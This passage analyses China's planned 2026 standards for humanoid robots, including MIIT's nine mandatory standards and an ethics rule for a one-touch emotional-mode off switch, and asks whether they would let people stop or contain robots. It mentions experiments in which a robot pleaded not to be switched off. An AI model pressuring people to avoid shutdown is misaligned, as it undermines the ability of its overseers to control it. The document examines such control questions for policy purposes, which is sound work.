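China is writing more standards specifically for humanoids than the EU or the United States. Robot Today describes a national standard system from February 2026 with six parts, one of which covers safety and ethics. The system also grades a robot's intelligence on five levels. A high grade is no evidence that people can control the robot, and a more capable robot may be harder to contain. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft guideline from August calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028.

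The most important step for containment came on 2 December 2026, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing nine mandatory standards for humanoids. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December. The standards are still only planned, so manufacturers don't have to comply with anything yet.

*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposals cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, management of the whole machine, and ethics. It mentions no power cutoff independent of the AI, though the electrical and mechanical standards would be the natural place for one. Data recording would help investigators after an accident, and a tamper-proof identifier on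 each robot would help them find out who is responsible, but neither would stop a robot. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard, and they have an interest in keeping the requirements cheap.

The ethics standard would also require a switch that turns off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, and would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence. These rules could make robots easier to stop, since people in experiments hesitated to switch off a robot that pleaded with them. But the switch presumably works by changing the software's behaviour, so owners should not rely on it if they distrust the AI.
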